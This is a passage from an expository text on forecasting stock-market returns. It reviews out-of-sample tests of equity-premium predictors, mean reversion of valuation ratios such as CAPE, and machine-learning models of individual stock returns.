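Most later work responds to the final version of the study, Goyal and Welch (2007), which appeared in print in 2008. The study covers the predictors that economists had proposed most often, including valuation ratios, interest rates, inflation and companies' issues of new shares. For each predictor, Goyal and Welch regressed the equity premium on the previous year's value of the predictor, using only the data available at the time, and forecast the next year's premium. They then added that year to the data and repeated the process.

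The table shows some of the results for annual returns, with the out-of-sample R² measured against the historical mean. All the figures include a small penalty for the number of coefficients. The last column covers 1976 to 2005.

| Predictor | In-sample R², all years | Out-of-sample R², all years | Out-of-sample R², last 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.49% | −2.06% | −15.14% |
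| Earnings-price ratio | 1.08% | −1.78% | −5.98% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.20% | −1.72% | −29.31% |
| Investment-capital ratio | 6.63% | −1.77% | −18.02% |
| Net share issuance | 8.15% | −5.07% | −8.63% |
| Shares as a proportion of all new securities | 9.15% | 2.04% | −15.33% |

Only the last of these beat the historical mean over all years, and it did so because of the recession of 1973–75, after the first oil shock. The S&P 500 fell from 108 in October 1973 to 64 in September 1974, then recovered to 95 by the following June. Several other predictors also did unusually well in those years and badly afterwards. Combining the predictors did not help. A regression on all of them at once fitted the past well but forecast exceptionally badly, and switching each year to the combination with the best record so far gave an R² of −22.5%.

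One predictor seemed to be an exception only because of look-ahead bias. The economists Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson had built a measure of how much households consume relative to their wealth and income, using coefficients estimated from the whole sample. With those coefficients, its out-of-sample R² was 16.78%. When Goyal and Welch estimated the coefficients only from data available on each forecast date, the R² fell to −4.33%.

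Noise in the estimated coefficients could make even good predictors forecast badly. Goyal and Welch argue that this doesn't explain their results, because the noise should do most harm early on, when there are few data, whereas their models did well early and badly late. They also simulated a world in which the book-to-market ratio did predict returns, with a strength estimated from the full sample. Among the simulations with a significant in-sample result, 67% also had a significantly positive out-of-sample one, and none did as badly as the actual data. This is fairly strong evidence against a stable effect of that size. It is weaker evidence against a smaller effect, and the true effect may be smaller because estimates that researchers select for their significance tend to be too large.

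Results were more encouraging at five years. The investment-capital ratio, which compares business investment with the existing stock of capital, had an out-of-sample R² of 12.99%. In 1997 it implied a premium of −1% over the next five years, while the historical mean implied 31%. The actual premium was −23%. But thirty years contain only six separate five-year periods, and this one crash accounts for much of the success.

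### Newer predictors

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested 29 variables that 26 later papers had proposed as predictors of the equity premium, and retested the 17 original ones, with data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer variables no longer had a significant relation with the premium even in-sample. Half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample, which leaves at most nine or ten of the 29 that passed both tests.

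An earlier version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, uses data to 2020 and lists the results for each variable. The strongest predictor was aggregate accruals, the part of companies' reported profits that they have not yet received in cash. Its out-of-sample R² was 16.7% in one test on annual returns and 12.5% in another. Growth in consumer spending also passed both in-sample and out-of-sample tests, with an R² of 6.9% and 4.9% in two versions. Among the older predictors, the investment-capital ratio passed for quarterly returns, with 2.3%, and the Treasury bill rate narrowly passed for monthly ones, with 0.14%. A measure that Kelly and Pruitt built from the valuation ratios of many individual stocks had an in-sample R² of 3.8%, but its out-of-sample R² was −2.2%.

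The variables that pass have changed from one set of tests to the next. The proportion of new securities issued as shares, the one success in the earlier annual tests, now had a negative out-of-sample R². The investment-capital ratio, which had failed those annual tests, now passed at a quarterly frequency. The samples also include the years in which researchers discovered each variable, which favours the variables. With 46 candidates, a few would probably pass by luck, so relying even on those that passed would be rash.

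### Restricting and averaging the forecasts

Campbell and Thompson thought Goyal and Welch had tested the predictors too naively, because a sensible investor would not believe a regression that contradicted basic theory. Campbell and Thompson therefore proposed two restrictions. If the estimated coefficient has the wrong sign, the forecaster uses the historical mean instead. If the regression predicts a negative equity premium, the forecaster sets the forecast to zero, because investors should not accept a lower expected return on shares than on safe bills. They found that, with these restrictions, many regressions beat the historical mean, though by small amounts.

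If the true expected premium is positive, the zero floor always brings a negative forecast closer to it by raising the forecast to zero. The floor also helped because many models were pessimistic in the 1980s and 1990s, when shares did very well.

Goyal and Welch tested the restrictions on monthly returns and agreed that they were reasonable. The rule on signs made little difference, but the floor mattered a great deal and applied to the dividend yield's forecasts in 54.2% of months. Of the eleven predictors with a significant in-sample relation to the premium, four had a positive out-of-sample R² after the restrictions, between 0.15% and 0.30%. All four had a negative R² over the last thirty years. One of the four compares the valuations of high-risk and low-risk stocks, and its success depended on the floor's effect in the 66 months ending in January 1963.

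By the formula in the previous section, an R² of 0.3% would add about 1.2% a year to the return of an investor with γ = 3. Goyal and Welch confirm that some of the restricted forecasts would have been valuable to such an investor. Forecasts based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates would have been worth about 1.7% a year, but about half of that benefit came from holding more shares in a period when shares did well. Forecasts based on the dividend-price ratio would have cost the investor about 1.2% a year despite their positive R².

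The restrictions improve the forecasts but don't make them reliable. Thirty years of poor forecasts don't prove that the predictors have no value, because thirty years is too short a period to detect an R² this small. An investor who uses these predictors is therefore relying mainly on theory.

In *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction* (2010), David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou tried a different remedy. They ran separate regressions on fifteen of the standard predictors and averaged the fifteen forecasts for each quarter. Löffler (2021), who replicated the work in *Equity Premium Forecasts Tend to Perform Worse Against a Buy-and-Hold Benchmark*, reports that from 1965 to 2005 the individual regressions did not improve on the historical mean's squared error. The combined forecasts did, and the simple average was the most accurate.

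Averaging works here for two reasons. If fifteen forecasts contain independent estimation errors of equal variance, the error in their average has only a fifteenth of that variance. The real gain is smaller because predictors such as the dividend and earnings yields tend to be wrong together. Averaging also divides each predictor's coefficient by fifteen, which keeps the combined forecast close to the historical mean. Nothing keeps a single regression on every predictor close to the mean in this way, which helps to explain why it did so badly in Goyal and Welch's test.

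Rapach, Strauss and Zhou linked their forecasts to the real economy and found the gains concentrated in recessions. That fits the theory that investors demand a higher premium in bad times. It also means the evidence rests on few events, since the United States had only six recessions between 1965 and 2005.

### Would an investor have done better by holding shares?

Researchers usually convert forecasts into money by imagining an investor who sets the proportion of wealth in shares each period:

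proportion in shares = predicted premium ÷ (γ × variance of returns)

They compare this investor with another who follows the same rule but uses the historical mean as the forecast. The difference, after allowing for risk, is the annual fee the investor would pay for the better forecast. In Löffler's replication, the simple average of fifteen forecasts was worth 2.39% a year.

But when Löffler used buying and holding shares as the benchmark instead, the gain from the average forecast became a loss of 0.14% a year. The gain from a second version, which gave more weight to predictors with better recent records, fell from 2.64% to 0.11%. Neither result was close to significant.

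The strategy based on the historical mean is a weak benchmark. Löffler compared it with buy-and-hold in every fifty-year sample between 1926 and 2020, using the first twenty years for estimation and the last thirty for the test. Buy-and-hold had the higher Sharpe ratio in 92.2% of the samples and was better for an investor with γ = 3 in 84.1%. Part of the reason may be that the strategy's formula leads the investor to make large bets based on noisy estimates of risk. With a predicted premium of 0.5% a month and a monthly variance of 0.1875%, the formula puts 89% of the investor's wealth in shares. If a few calm years lower the estimated variance to 0.12%, the proportion rises to 139%, which means borrowing to buy more.

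This weakness can make a forecast look valuable even when it contains no information about when to buy. In data for 1990 to 2014, Löffler added a constant 0.81 percentage points to the historical mean every month. The new forecast was worth 1.39% a year only because it kept the investor heavily in shares.

Löffler also re-examined a forecast that Rapach, Ringgenberg and Zhou had based on short interest, the amount of stock that investors have borrowed and sold, betting that its price will fall. The forecast gained 4.17% a year over the historical-mean strategy and 2.46% over buy-and-hold. The gain over buy-and-hold was not statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.25, but it would be large if real, and 25 years of data are too few to be sure. In the retest by Welch and colleagues, short interest had a significantly positive out-of-sample R² of 0.74%, but its in-sample relation with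 returns was too weak for it to pass.

Löffler's results do not contradict the accuracy gains that Rapach, Strauss and Zhou found, because buy-and-hold does not produce a numerical forecast. The average of fifteen regressions may still be better than the historical mean for someone who needs an expected return.

### Very large models

The regressions so far use at most a few dozen predictors. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), by Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou, transforms fifteen standard predictors into as many as 12,000 random nonlinear combinations and estimates a coefficient for each, sometimes from only twelve months of returns. Ordinary regression cannot choose among the countless sets of coefficients that fit twelve returns perfectly, so the paper uses ridge regression, which favours small coefficients. The returns from trading on the forecasts generally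 improved as the models grew, although conventional statistics would lead one to expect terrible forecasts from such large models.

Stefan Nagel, in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025), offers a much less exciting explanation. A ridge regression's forecast is always a weighted sum of the returns in its training data:

forecast = w(1) × r(1) + w(2) × r(2) + … + w(12) × r(12)

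Here r is the return in each of the twelve months, and the weights w depend only on the predictors. With thousands of random transformations, a month gets a large weight if its predictors were similar to today's. Valuation ratios and interest rates change slowly, so within a single year the most similar months are nearly always the latest ones. The model therefore averages recent returns, with more weight on the most recent. This is a momentum strategy, which buys after the market has risen. When the predictors are volatile, even recent months are less similar to today, so all the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions.

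Nagel tested this with artificial returns that tended to reverse, so that rises usually preceded falls. A method that learned from its training data should have switched to betting against recent moves. The model still produced the same momentum strategy as before, and it performed poorly. On this account, the model did well on real data because momentum with smaller positions in volatile times happened to work in the American market, not because it had learned any relation between the fifteen predictors and future returns.

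Nagel's argument is persuasive for training periods as short as a year. It is weaker for longer ones, where the months most like the present may be decades back, and it does not refute the idea that a large model with small coefficients can forecast well. But it does show that the historical mean is too weak a benchmark for such a model. The model should also have to beat a simple momentum rule that uses no predictors and trades less when markets are volatile.

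## Forecasting valuation ratios against a no-change forecast

Valuation ratios have usually come back towards their average, whereas share prices can rise for a century without returning to an earlier level. The best-known ratio is CAPE, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio. It divides the market's real price by its average real earnings over ten years, so that a single recession doesn't distort it. In American data to 2025, CAPE ranged from 4.8 to 44.4 and averaged 17.6 (Estrada 2026, *Multiples for Valuation*). A forecaster should therefore be able to beat a no-change forecast of the ratio by predicting a move back towards the average.

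Forecasting a valuation ratio is a different task from using the ratio to forecast returns. Forecasts of the ratio are compared with a no-change forecast, while forecasts of returns are compared with the historical mean. A forecaster who fails to beat the no-change forecast can still beat the historical mean, because shares bought at a high dividend yield pay more income even if the ratio never moves.

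### How long a no-change forecast should win

Let x(t) be the logarithm of the ratio in year t and m its long-run mean. The simplest model of a ratio that returns to its mean is

x(t+1) − m = φ × [x(t) − m] + e(t+1)

The persistence φ is the proportion of this year's gap from the mean that remains, on average, a year later. With φ = 0.9, a gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.27 after one year. After h years, a proportion φ^h of the gap remains. If φ is 1, the gap has no tendency to shrink and the ratio is a random walk.

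Let V be the variance of the ratio around its mean. The gap in h years' time will be φ^h times today's gap plus the shocks that arrive in between. Today's gap contributes φ^2h × V to the variance, so the shocks must contribute the rest, V(1 − φ^2h). Nobody can forecast the shocks, so this is the lowest mean squared error possible. A no-change forecast adds a further error because it expects the whole gap to last, and a forecast of the long-run mean adds one because it expects the gap to vanish:

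best possible forecast: V(1 − φ^2h)

no change: V(1 − φ^2h) + V(1 − φ^h)² = 2V(1 − φ^h)

long-run mean: V(1 − φ^2h) + Vφ^2h = V

No change therefore beats the long-run mean as long as φ^h is above one half. The two tie at the half-life, when half the gap has gone:

half-life = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(φ)

With φ = 0.9, the half-life is 6.6 years. The best forecast always lies between today's ratio and the mean, and it is closer to today's ratio until the half-life. The table gives each error as a multiple of V.

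| Horizon | No change | Long-run mean | Best possible | Reduction from no change to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 5% |
| 3 years | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 14% |
| 5 years | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 20% |
| 10 years | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 33% |
| 20 years | 1.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 44% |

The reduction in the last column equals (1 − φ^h) ÷ 2, so it can never exceed 50%. Although the ratio is certain to revert in the long run, almost all of next year's change is noise, so the reduction at one year is only 5% even for a forecaster who knows φ and m exactly.

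These figures are averages over all starting points. The gain from predicting reversion grows with the square of the gap between today's ratio and its mean, so it is zero when the ratio is at its mean and four times the average gain when the ratio is two standard deviations away. At two standard deviations, the best forecast reduces the squared error of the no-change forecast by 17% at one year and by 66% at ten.

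### Uncertain persistence and a shifting mean

A real forecaster has to estimate both φ and m. With φ = 0.9, the best model's mean squared error at one year is only 0.01V lower than the no-change forecast's. Estimating two coefficients from N years of data adds about 0.38V/N to the model's error, so the forecaster needs about 38 years of data to match the no-change forecast, and probably somewhat more because the series is so persistent.

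Ordinary regression also tends to underestimate φ in short samples, by roughly (1 + 3φ)/N. With fifty years of data and a true φ of 0.9, the estimate will typically be about 0.83. The forecaster would then put the half-life at 3.6 years instead of 6.6 and predict reversion much too soon.

The mean is even harder to estimate, because the ratio can stay on one side of it for decades. With φ = 0.9, 78 years of data determine the mean about as precisely as five independent observations would.

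The mean of a valuation ratio may also shift. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh (2006), in *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence*, studied the dividend-price ratio of American shares from 1927 to 2004. Its correlation from one year to the next was 0.91, and a standard test couldn't rule out a random walk. But tests for a shift in the mean strongly favoured either one shift, in 1991, or two, in 1954 and 1994. The 1991 shift lowered the mean of the log ratio by 0.86, so the normal price for a given dividend became 2.4 times as high.

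When Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh subtracted each period's own mean, the yearly correlation fell to 0.77 with one shift and 0.61 with two. As values of φ, these imply half-lives of 2.7 and 1.4 years, compared with 7.3 for the raw series. The ratio then looks far more predictable, but only in hindsight. Subtracting separate means from shorter periods lowers the measured persistence of almost any slow-moving series, even one whose mean never shifted. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledge that no finite sample can conclusively distinguish a permanent shift from a very long-lasting one.

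Fairly small economic changes could produce a shift this large. In the Gordon growth model, the whole change in 1991 would follow if the return investors require fell by 2.6 percentage points or if long-run dividend growth rose by 2.5 points. Companies also began paying out less of their profit as dividends, but Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh attribute less than a quarter of the change to that. The earnings-price ratio shifted at nearly the same time.

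A shift in the mean harms forecasts of reversion much more than a no-change forecast. Suppose the log dividend-price ratio has settled at its new mean, 0.86 below the old one. A forecaster who still uses the old mean, with φ = 0.9, expects the ratio to rise by 0.56 over ten years. If dividends don't grow, the price would have to fall by 43%. The forecaster will repeat roughly the same error every year, while a no-change forecast will be right on average.

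Even after a forecaster detects a shift in the mean of the dividend-price ratio, the new mean is hard to estimate. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh forecast each year's return from 1946 onwards with a dividend-price ratio that they adjusted for shifts using only the data available at the time. The adjusted ratio forecast better than the raw ratio but was still slightly less accurate than the historical-mean forecast. Its root mean squared error was between 16.5% and 16.8%, depending on how they detected shifts, compared with 15.6% when they used the whole sample to find a single shift and both means. When they supplied the true means but left the forecaster to work out the timing of the shift, the error was 15.9%. The main difficulty was therefore estimating the new mean. An investor who realised in 2001 that the mean had shifted in 1995 would have had six observations to estimate it from.

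Changes in CAPE are also partly predictable without mean reversion, because next year's ten-year earnings average will include nine of the years in today's. If real earnings average 125, the oldest year's were 100 and next year's are likely to be 150, the average is likely to rise to 130. CAPE would then fall by about 4% if the real price stayed the same. Some of a CAPE forecast's accuracy can come from this arithmetic.

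### From the ratio to returns

John Campbell and Robert Shiller showed in 1988 how a valuation ratio is tied to later returns. Van Nieuwerburgh and Koijen (2007), in *Financial Economics, Return Predictability, and Market Efficiency*, set out the argument, which starts from an approximation for one year's return. With dp for the log dividend-price ratio,

return(t+1) ≈ k + dividend growth(t+1) + dp(t) − ρ × dp(t+1)

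where k is a constant and ρ is about 0.96. Shareholders gain when dividends grow and when dp falls, because a fall in dp means that buyers pay more for each dollar of dividends. Solving for dp(t), and then replacing dp(t+1), dp(t+2) and so on in the same way, gives

dp(t) − mean = expected sum over j = 1, 2, 3, … of ρ^(j−1) × [excess return(t+j) − excess dividend growth(t+j)]

Here "excess" means the difference from the long-run average. The only further assumption is that the ratio does not drift away for ever. If shares are expensive relative to dividends, either dividends will grow unusually fast or returns will be unusually low.

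The decomposition can't show which of the two will happen. In data from 1927 to 2004, a dividend-price ratio 10% above its mean preceded a return about 0.9 percentage points higher the next year, and almost no difference in dividend growth. So most of the adjustment seems to come through returns. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh found a coefficient that large in 6.8% of their simulations of a world without predictability.

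The decomposition also connects the two forecasting tasks. If a and b are the slopes from regressing next year's return and next year's dividend growth on dp, then

a − b = 1 − ρφ

The more persistent the ratio, the less it helps to forecast next year's return. But even if φ is 1, so that no change is the best forecast of the ratio, the right-hand side is still about 0.04 because a higher dividend yield brings extra income. At a yield of 4.4% instead of 4%, an investor earns 0.4 percentage points more a year without any change in the ratio.

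Persistence also explains why the ratio predicts ten-year returns better than annual ones. With φ = 0.945, Van Nieuwerburgh and Koijen's estimate for the unadjusted ratio, the slope for a ten-year return is about 7.9 times the one-year slope, while the noise grows only about 3.2 times (the square root of ten). An R² of 3.8% at one year would rise to roughly 23% at ten. The larger R² is not separate evidence of predictability, because it reflects the same weak relationship added up over a longer period.

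A method by Ferreira and Santa-Clara (2011), in *Forecasting stock market returns*, makes use of the income effect and avoids forecasting reversion at all. They split the return into three parts:

return = dividend-price ratio + earnings growth + growth in the price-earnings ratio

In the simplest version, the forecaster keeps the dividend-price ratio at its latest value, sets earnings growth to its average over the past twenty years and assumes the price-earnings ratio won't change. With a dividend-price ratio of 2% and average growth of 5%, the forecast return is 7%. This "sum-of-the-parts" forecast had an out-of-sample R² against the historical mean of more than 1.3% for monthly returns and 13.4% for annual ones, while ordinary regressions in a similar test typically had a negative R².

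The method probably works because it leaves little to estimate. It has no regression slope, and its assumption of an unchanged price-earnings ratio is nearly optimal over a month or a year. Still, by Campbell and Thompson's formula, a monthly R² of 1.3% would more than double an investor's average premium, a suspiciously large gain. Faria and Verona (2018), in *Forecasting stock market returns by summing the frequency-decomposed parts*, raised the monthly R² to 2.60% by separating slow from fast movements in each part and using only some of them. Choosing which movements to keep gives a researcher another way to fit the forecast to past data.

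### Forecasts ten years ahead

Assuming an unchanged ratio should make forecasts less accurate over ten years. *Estimating Long-Term Expected Returns* (Ma, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing this directly. It forecasts the S&P 500's annualised return over the following ten years, using data available at each date. One model adds the current dividend yield to past dividend growth, which implies an unchanged valuation. Another adds a predicted change in valuation, from a regression on a version of CAPE that includes reinvested dividends. The table shows these and three other models. Errors are in percentage points a year, and R² is measured against the historical mean.

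| Model | Average absolute error, 1891–2020 | R², 1891–2020 | Average absolute error, 1988–2020 | R², 1988–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 4.16 | 0% | 4.03 | 0% |
| Regression on dividend yield | 4.45 | −11.5% | 4.28 | −4.2% |
| Regression on CAPE | 3.75 | 20.4% | 4.92 | −9.7% |
| Yield + growth, unchanged valuation | 4.24 | 2.6% | 4.44 | −5.0% |
| Yield + growth + change predicted from CAPE | 3.52 | 30.5% | 3.95 | 24.2% |
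| Regression on net payout yield | 3.84 | 51.5% | 2.76 | 53.8% |

Over the full period, the model that assumed an unchanged valuation was about as accurate as the historical mean. Predicting a change in valuation from CAPE reduced the average absolute error by 16% relative to the historical mean. It reduced the squared error by nearly 30% relative to the unchanged-valuation model, although the two test periods probably differ slightly because CAPE requires ten years of prior earnings. This fits the theory, in which no change is a weak forecast of the ratio at ten years.

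The gain has been much less dependable since 1988. The model that adds CAPE to yield and growth had an average error only 0.08 points below the historical mean's, and a regression on CAPE alone did worse than the mean. The R² of 24% is more favourable, probably because the model avoided a few very large errors.

Net payout yield, which counts dividends and share buybacks minus money raised from new shares, did much better in the recent period. But Ma and colleagues prefer the CAPE model because it performed best across all their measures, including portfolio tests. They compared fifteen models, so the best model's score probably overstates its future performance.

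#### How many decades are there?

A serious objection to all these results is that ten-year returns overlap, so a century of data contains only about ten independent outcomes, no matter how many forecasts a researcher makes.

In Estrada's data, the correlation between the CAPE yield (the inverse of CAPE) and the real return over the next ten years was 0.51. With about 540 overlapping quarterly observations, the usual formula gives a t-statistic of nearly 14. Estrada also calculated the correlation from non-overlapping decades and again got 0.51. But there are only about fourteen such decades, so the t-statistic is about 2.05, just below the 2.18 needed for significance at the 5% level with so few observations.

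Ma and colleagues reply that overlap doesn't bias out-of-sample measures such as mean squared error. That is correct, but overlap still leaves those measures imprecise, because the full test covers only thirteen separate decades and the period since 1988 only three. In their simulations, a dividend-yield model that was correct by construction could easily have had an out-of-sample R² as low as the −11.5% in the table. The dividend yield's failure is therefore weak evidence against it, and a success based on the same number of decades deserves similar caution. Ma and colleagues also mention that surviving markets tend to show reversion. A market that became cheap and then collapsed for good would not have left a century of data to study.

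#### Are extreme ratios more informative?

Estrada argues that valuation ratios are useful mainly when they are very high or very low. In quarters when the CAPE yield was in its top or bottom 25%, its correlation with the next ten years' real return was 0.66, compared with 0.09 when the yield was in its middle 50%.

Most of this difference comes from how the sample is divided. Suppose returns are linearly related to the CAPE yield, with the same amount of noise at every yield. Restricting the sample to the middle removes most of the variation in the yield, which lowers the correlation, while keeping only the extremes raises it. If the yield is normally distributed, an overall correlation of 0.51 implies about 0.63 for the extremes and 0.22 for the middle. For the ordinary earnings yield, the overall correlation of 0.48 implies 0.60 and 0.20, and Estrada found 0.61 and 0.18. The results therefore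 provide little evidence that the relationship is stronger at the extremes. The practical advice still holds, because a forecast from a middling ratio is close to the historical mean.

Estrada's out-of-sample results deserve less weight. The first forecast dates from early 1876, but the regression behind it uses ten-year returns that started in 1871 or later, and nobody could have known the first of those until 1881. Every later forecast has the same look-ahead bias. Estrada also concedes that classifying a ratio as extreme requires knowing the full range of ratios up to 2025.

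The reported accuracy is also implausible. Estrada gives the average absolute error of the CAPE forecasts as 0.86 percentage points a year. Ten-year annualised returns have a standard deviation of about five points, and the forecasts had a correlation of 0.56 with the outcomes, so they should miss by more than three points on average. The 0.86 is almost certainly a quarterly figure. Four times 0.86 is 3.4, which is close to Ma and colleagues' result.

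### Attempts to improve CAPE

Several researchers think CAPE has forecast poorly in recent decades because of how analysts calculate or use it. Siegel (2016), in *The Shiller CAPE Ratio*, blames changes in accounting rules. Companies must now immediately record some declines in asset values as losses, which lowers reported earnings and raises CAPE. When he used corporate profits from the national accounts instead, the forecasts were more accurate and considerably more optimistic. His optimism about returns proved justified, but the accounting argument explains less now, because the huge losses of 2008 and 2009 have dropped out of the ten-year average, yet CAPE is higher than it was in 2016.

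Economists at the fund manager Vanguard argue that CAPE forecasts have become less accurate since 1985 because the regressions assume a return to a fixed average. They made the normal level of CAPE depend on real bond yields instead, which reduced out-of-sample errors by as much as 50%, according to their abstract in Quantpedia's *How to Improve Shiller's CAPE Ratio*. This is sensible, since investors should pay more for shares when bonds offer little. But the economists proposed it after low bond yields and high share valuations had already coincided for years, so the test was not truly out of sample.

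A more recent proposal changes which companies' earnings are averaged. The ordinary CAPE divides the price of today's index members by the past earnings of whichever companies were members at the time. *Uncloaking CAPE* had already raised the question of whether the past earnings of current members would be better. In *CAPE ratios and long term returns*, Ma and colleagues calculate a separate CAPE for each company in the index and average the results, weighted by market value. They report an out-of-sample R² of more than 50% for ten-year returns.

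The weighting makes a considerable difference. Suppose an index has two companies, one with a market value of 900 and average earnings of 30, for a CAPE of 30, and the other with a market value of 100 and average earnings of 20, for a CAPE of 5. The ordinary method gives 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20, which is the same as weighting the two CAPEs by earnings. The new measure weights them by market value, which gives 27.5, so companies with high market values relative to their earnings have more influence on the result.

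LeCompte (2026), in *CAPE Ratio (P/E10) Based on Index Component CAPEs*, reports that the June 2026 revision of the study uses prices and earnings from 1955 to 2024, with forecasts starting in 1974. The stock-by-stock CAPE had an R² of 57%, against 47% for the ordinary CAPE. Klement, in *Improving CAPE, one stock at a time*, gives average absolute errors of 3.1 percentage points for the stock-by-stock CAPE and 3.5 for the ordinary one.

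Alpha Architect's *CAPE ratios and Long Term Returns* adds that the improvement was statistically significant, held up after corrections for testing several versions and was greater in the later part of the sample. Matching prices with the earnings of the same companies makes sense, but the test period contains only five separate decades. The ordinary CAPE's 47% is far above the 20% in Ma and colleagues' earlier regression on CAPE alone, which suggests that the regression method and the choice of period matter more than the new way of calculating the ratio.

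### The record of CAPE-based warnings

In 1998, Campbell and Shiller issued the most famous warning, which Estrada describes as a prediction that the stock market would fall by 40% in real terms over the next ten years. The S&P 500 instead rose by about 10% from January 1998 to January 2008, after inflation and excluding dividends. From January 2000 to January 2010, it fell by 39%. Estrada calls the article prescient, and it was right that the market was dangerously expensive. But its numerical forecast failed over the decade it covered, and an investor who sold in early 1998 would have missed two years of large gains.

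In January 2018, Research Affiliates' *CAPE Fear* repeated the warning more carefully. The investment firm accepted that CAPE was no use for timing the market's turning points, but called it a powerful predictor of long-term returns. It argued that most or all of the reasons for a high CAPE were temporary. A version at Advisor Perspectives put the ratio at 32, while analysts disagreed over whether its normal level was 16, 20 or higher.

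CAPE has since risen instead of falling. Leger (2026), in *Shiller CAPE Ratio*, puts it at 40.3, the highest since it reached 44.2 in late 1999. A no-change forecast made in January 2018 has so far missed by 0.23 in logarithms, while a forecast of the long-run average of 17.6 has missed by 0.83. In late 1999, the average was the better forecast. Ten years later CAPE was about 20, so no change missed by 0.79 and the average by only 0.13. Klement concludes that CAPE hasn't worked in the United States for about fifteen years but has continued to do well in other countries.

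Leger's CAPE-based model predicts a return of 1.3% a year, before inflation, over the next sixteen years, although Leger finds valuations of little use for predicting returns over the next one to five. The sixteen-year figure is very uncertain because a century contains only six separate periods of that length. It also depends heavily on the level to which CAPE is assumed to return. With φ = 0.9 and a normal level of 17.6, the expected fall in CAPE would reduce returns by about 5.4 percentage points a year over the next decade. If the normal level is now 32.6, the average of the past ten years, the reduction is 1.4 points, and under a no-change forecast it is zero.

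## Machine-learning and language models on individual stocks

Models of individual stocks can learn from thousands of returns a month, rather than the one available to models of the whole market, and they can compare companies that differ in size, profit and recent performance. But each stock's return is much noisier than the market's, which changes the benchmark.

### Why the benchmark is zero

For a single stock, the usual benchmark is a forecast that the return will equal the bill rate. Over a day or a month, this is almost the same as forecasting no change in the price. It is usually harder to beat than the historical-mean forecast, even though it looks cruder.

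Let μ be a stock's true average monthly return above the bill rate and σ the standard deviation of that return. A forecast of zero adds μ² to the mean squared error, because it ignores the average. The stock's own past mean, estimated from N months, adds σ²/N, because the estimate is noisy. The past mean is therefore the better forecast only if

N > (σ/μ)²

For the American market, with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108, that takes about 86 months. For a typical stock, which might have an average monthly return of 0.75% and a standard deviation of 15%, it takes 400 months, or 33 years, which is longer than most companies have been listed.

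A stock's mean return over only 36 past months is such a poor forecast that a model that always predicts zero would have an R² of about 2.5% against it. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) found a similar gap in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*. When they used each stock's own past mean instead of zero as the benchmark, the monthly R² of all their methods rose by roughly three percentage points.

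The average return across all stocks is a harder benchmark to beat than zero, and it is much easier to estimate than the average for one stock. With the same figures, a constant forecast of 0.75% for every stock would have an R² of about 0.25% against zero. As with the whole market, a small positive R² against zero may reflect only the average rise.

### How an R² of 0.4% can rank stocks

Gu and colleagues set the pattern for later work. They used nearly 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016 and described each by 94 characteristics, including its size, valuation, volatility and recent returns. Combining these with eight measures of the economy produced more than 900 predictors. They trained the models on the first 18 years of data, tuned them on the next 12, and tested them on 1987 to 2016. They retrained the models each year with another year of data.

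Measured against a forecast of zero, an ordinary regression on all the predictors had a monthly R² of −3.46%, while one restricted to size, valuation and past returns had 0.16%. Methods that combine many decision trees reached about 0.33%, and the best neural network reached 0.40%. Gu and colleagues attribute the improvement to interactions between predictors, which a plain regression misses. For example, a recent price fall may predict a different return for a small, rarely traded company than for a large one.

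An R² of 0.40% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.063 between forecasts and returns, or a hit rate of about 52% if returns are normally distributed. An investor can still use it by ranking all the stocks, buying the tenth with the highest forecasts and selling short the tenth with the lowest. If all of the R² comes from differences between stocks, the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.063 × 15% = 0.95% a month. The top tenth of a normal distribution lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and the bottom tenth equally far below, so the expected gap in returns is

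2 × 1.755 × 0.95% = 3.3% a month

The neural network's portfolio, with equal amounts in each stock, earned 3.27% a month and had an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.45. One stock's monthly noise of 15% is much larger than a forecast difference of 3%, but averaging across the roughly 600 stocks in each tenth reduces the noise. If the stocks' noise were independent, the gap between the two groups' monthly returns would have a standard deviation of less than 1%. The reported Sharpe ratio implies a standard deviation of about 4.6%, which is higher because stocks with similar characteristics move together.

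When Gu and colleagues weighted the stocks by market value, the return fell to 2.12% a month and the Sharpe ratio to 1.35. Much of the profit therefore came from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade.

### Predictors that investors could have known

The models had an advantage over investors in 1987 because researchers discovered many of the 94 characteristics later, often because they had predicted returns in the decades used to test the models. For example, growth in a company's assets became a well-known predictor only after a 2008 paper. Sterling Yan, a finance professor at Lehigh University, objects in Croft's *Are Machine Learning Investment Returns Overstated?* that such tests assume investors in the 1960s knew about variables that academics identified decades later.

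To remove this look-ahead bias, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, mechanically combined items from company accounts into more than 18,000 signals, published or not. Decision trees then selected the useful ones using only past data. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a stock's monthly returns over the past ten years. The table shows average monthly returns from buying the top tenth of stocks and selling the bottom tenth. The test of the accounting signals covers 1987 to 2019.

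| Predictors | Equal amounts, before costs | Equal amounts, after costs | Weighted by value, before costs | Weighted by value, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published characteristics (Gu and colleagues) | 3.27% | – | 2.12% | – |
| 18,000 accounting signals | 0.95% | 0.73% | 0.40% | 0.25% |
| Past returns | 1.38% | −0.97% | 0.78% | −0.29% |

The accounting signals still predicted returns, but they earned less than a third as much as the published characteristics. By the arithmetic above, a return of 0.95% a month implies an R² of only about 0.03%. Predictability was marginal or insignificant among large companies.

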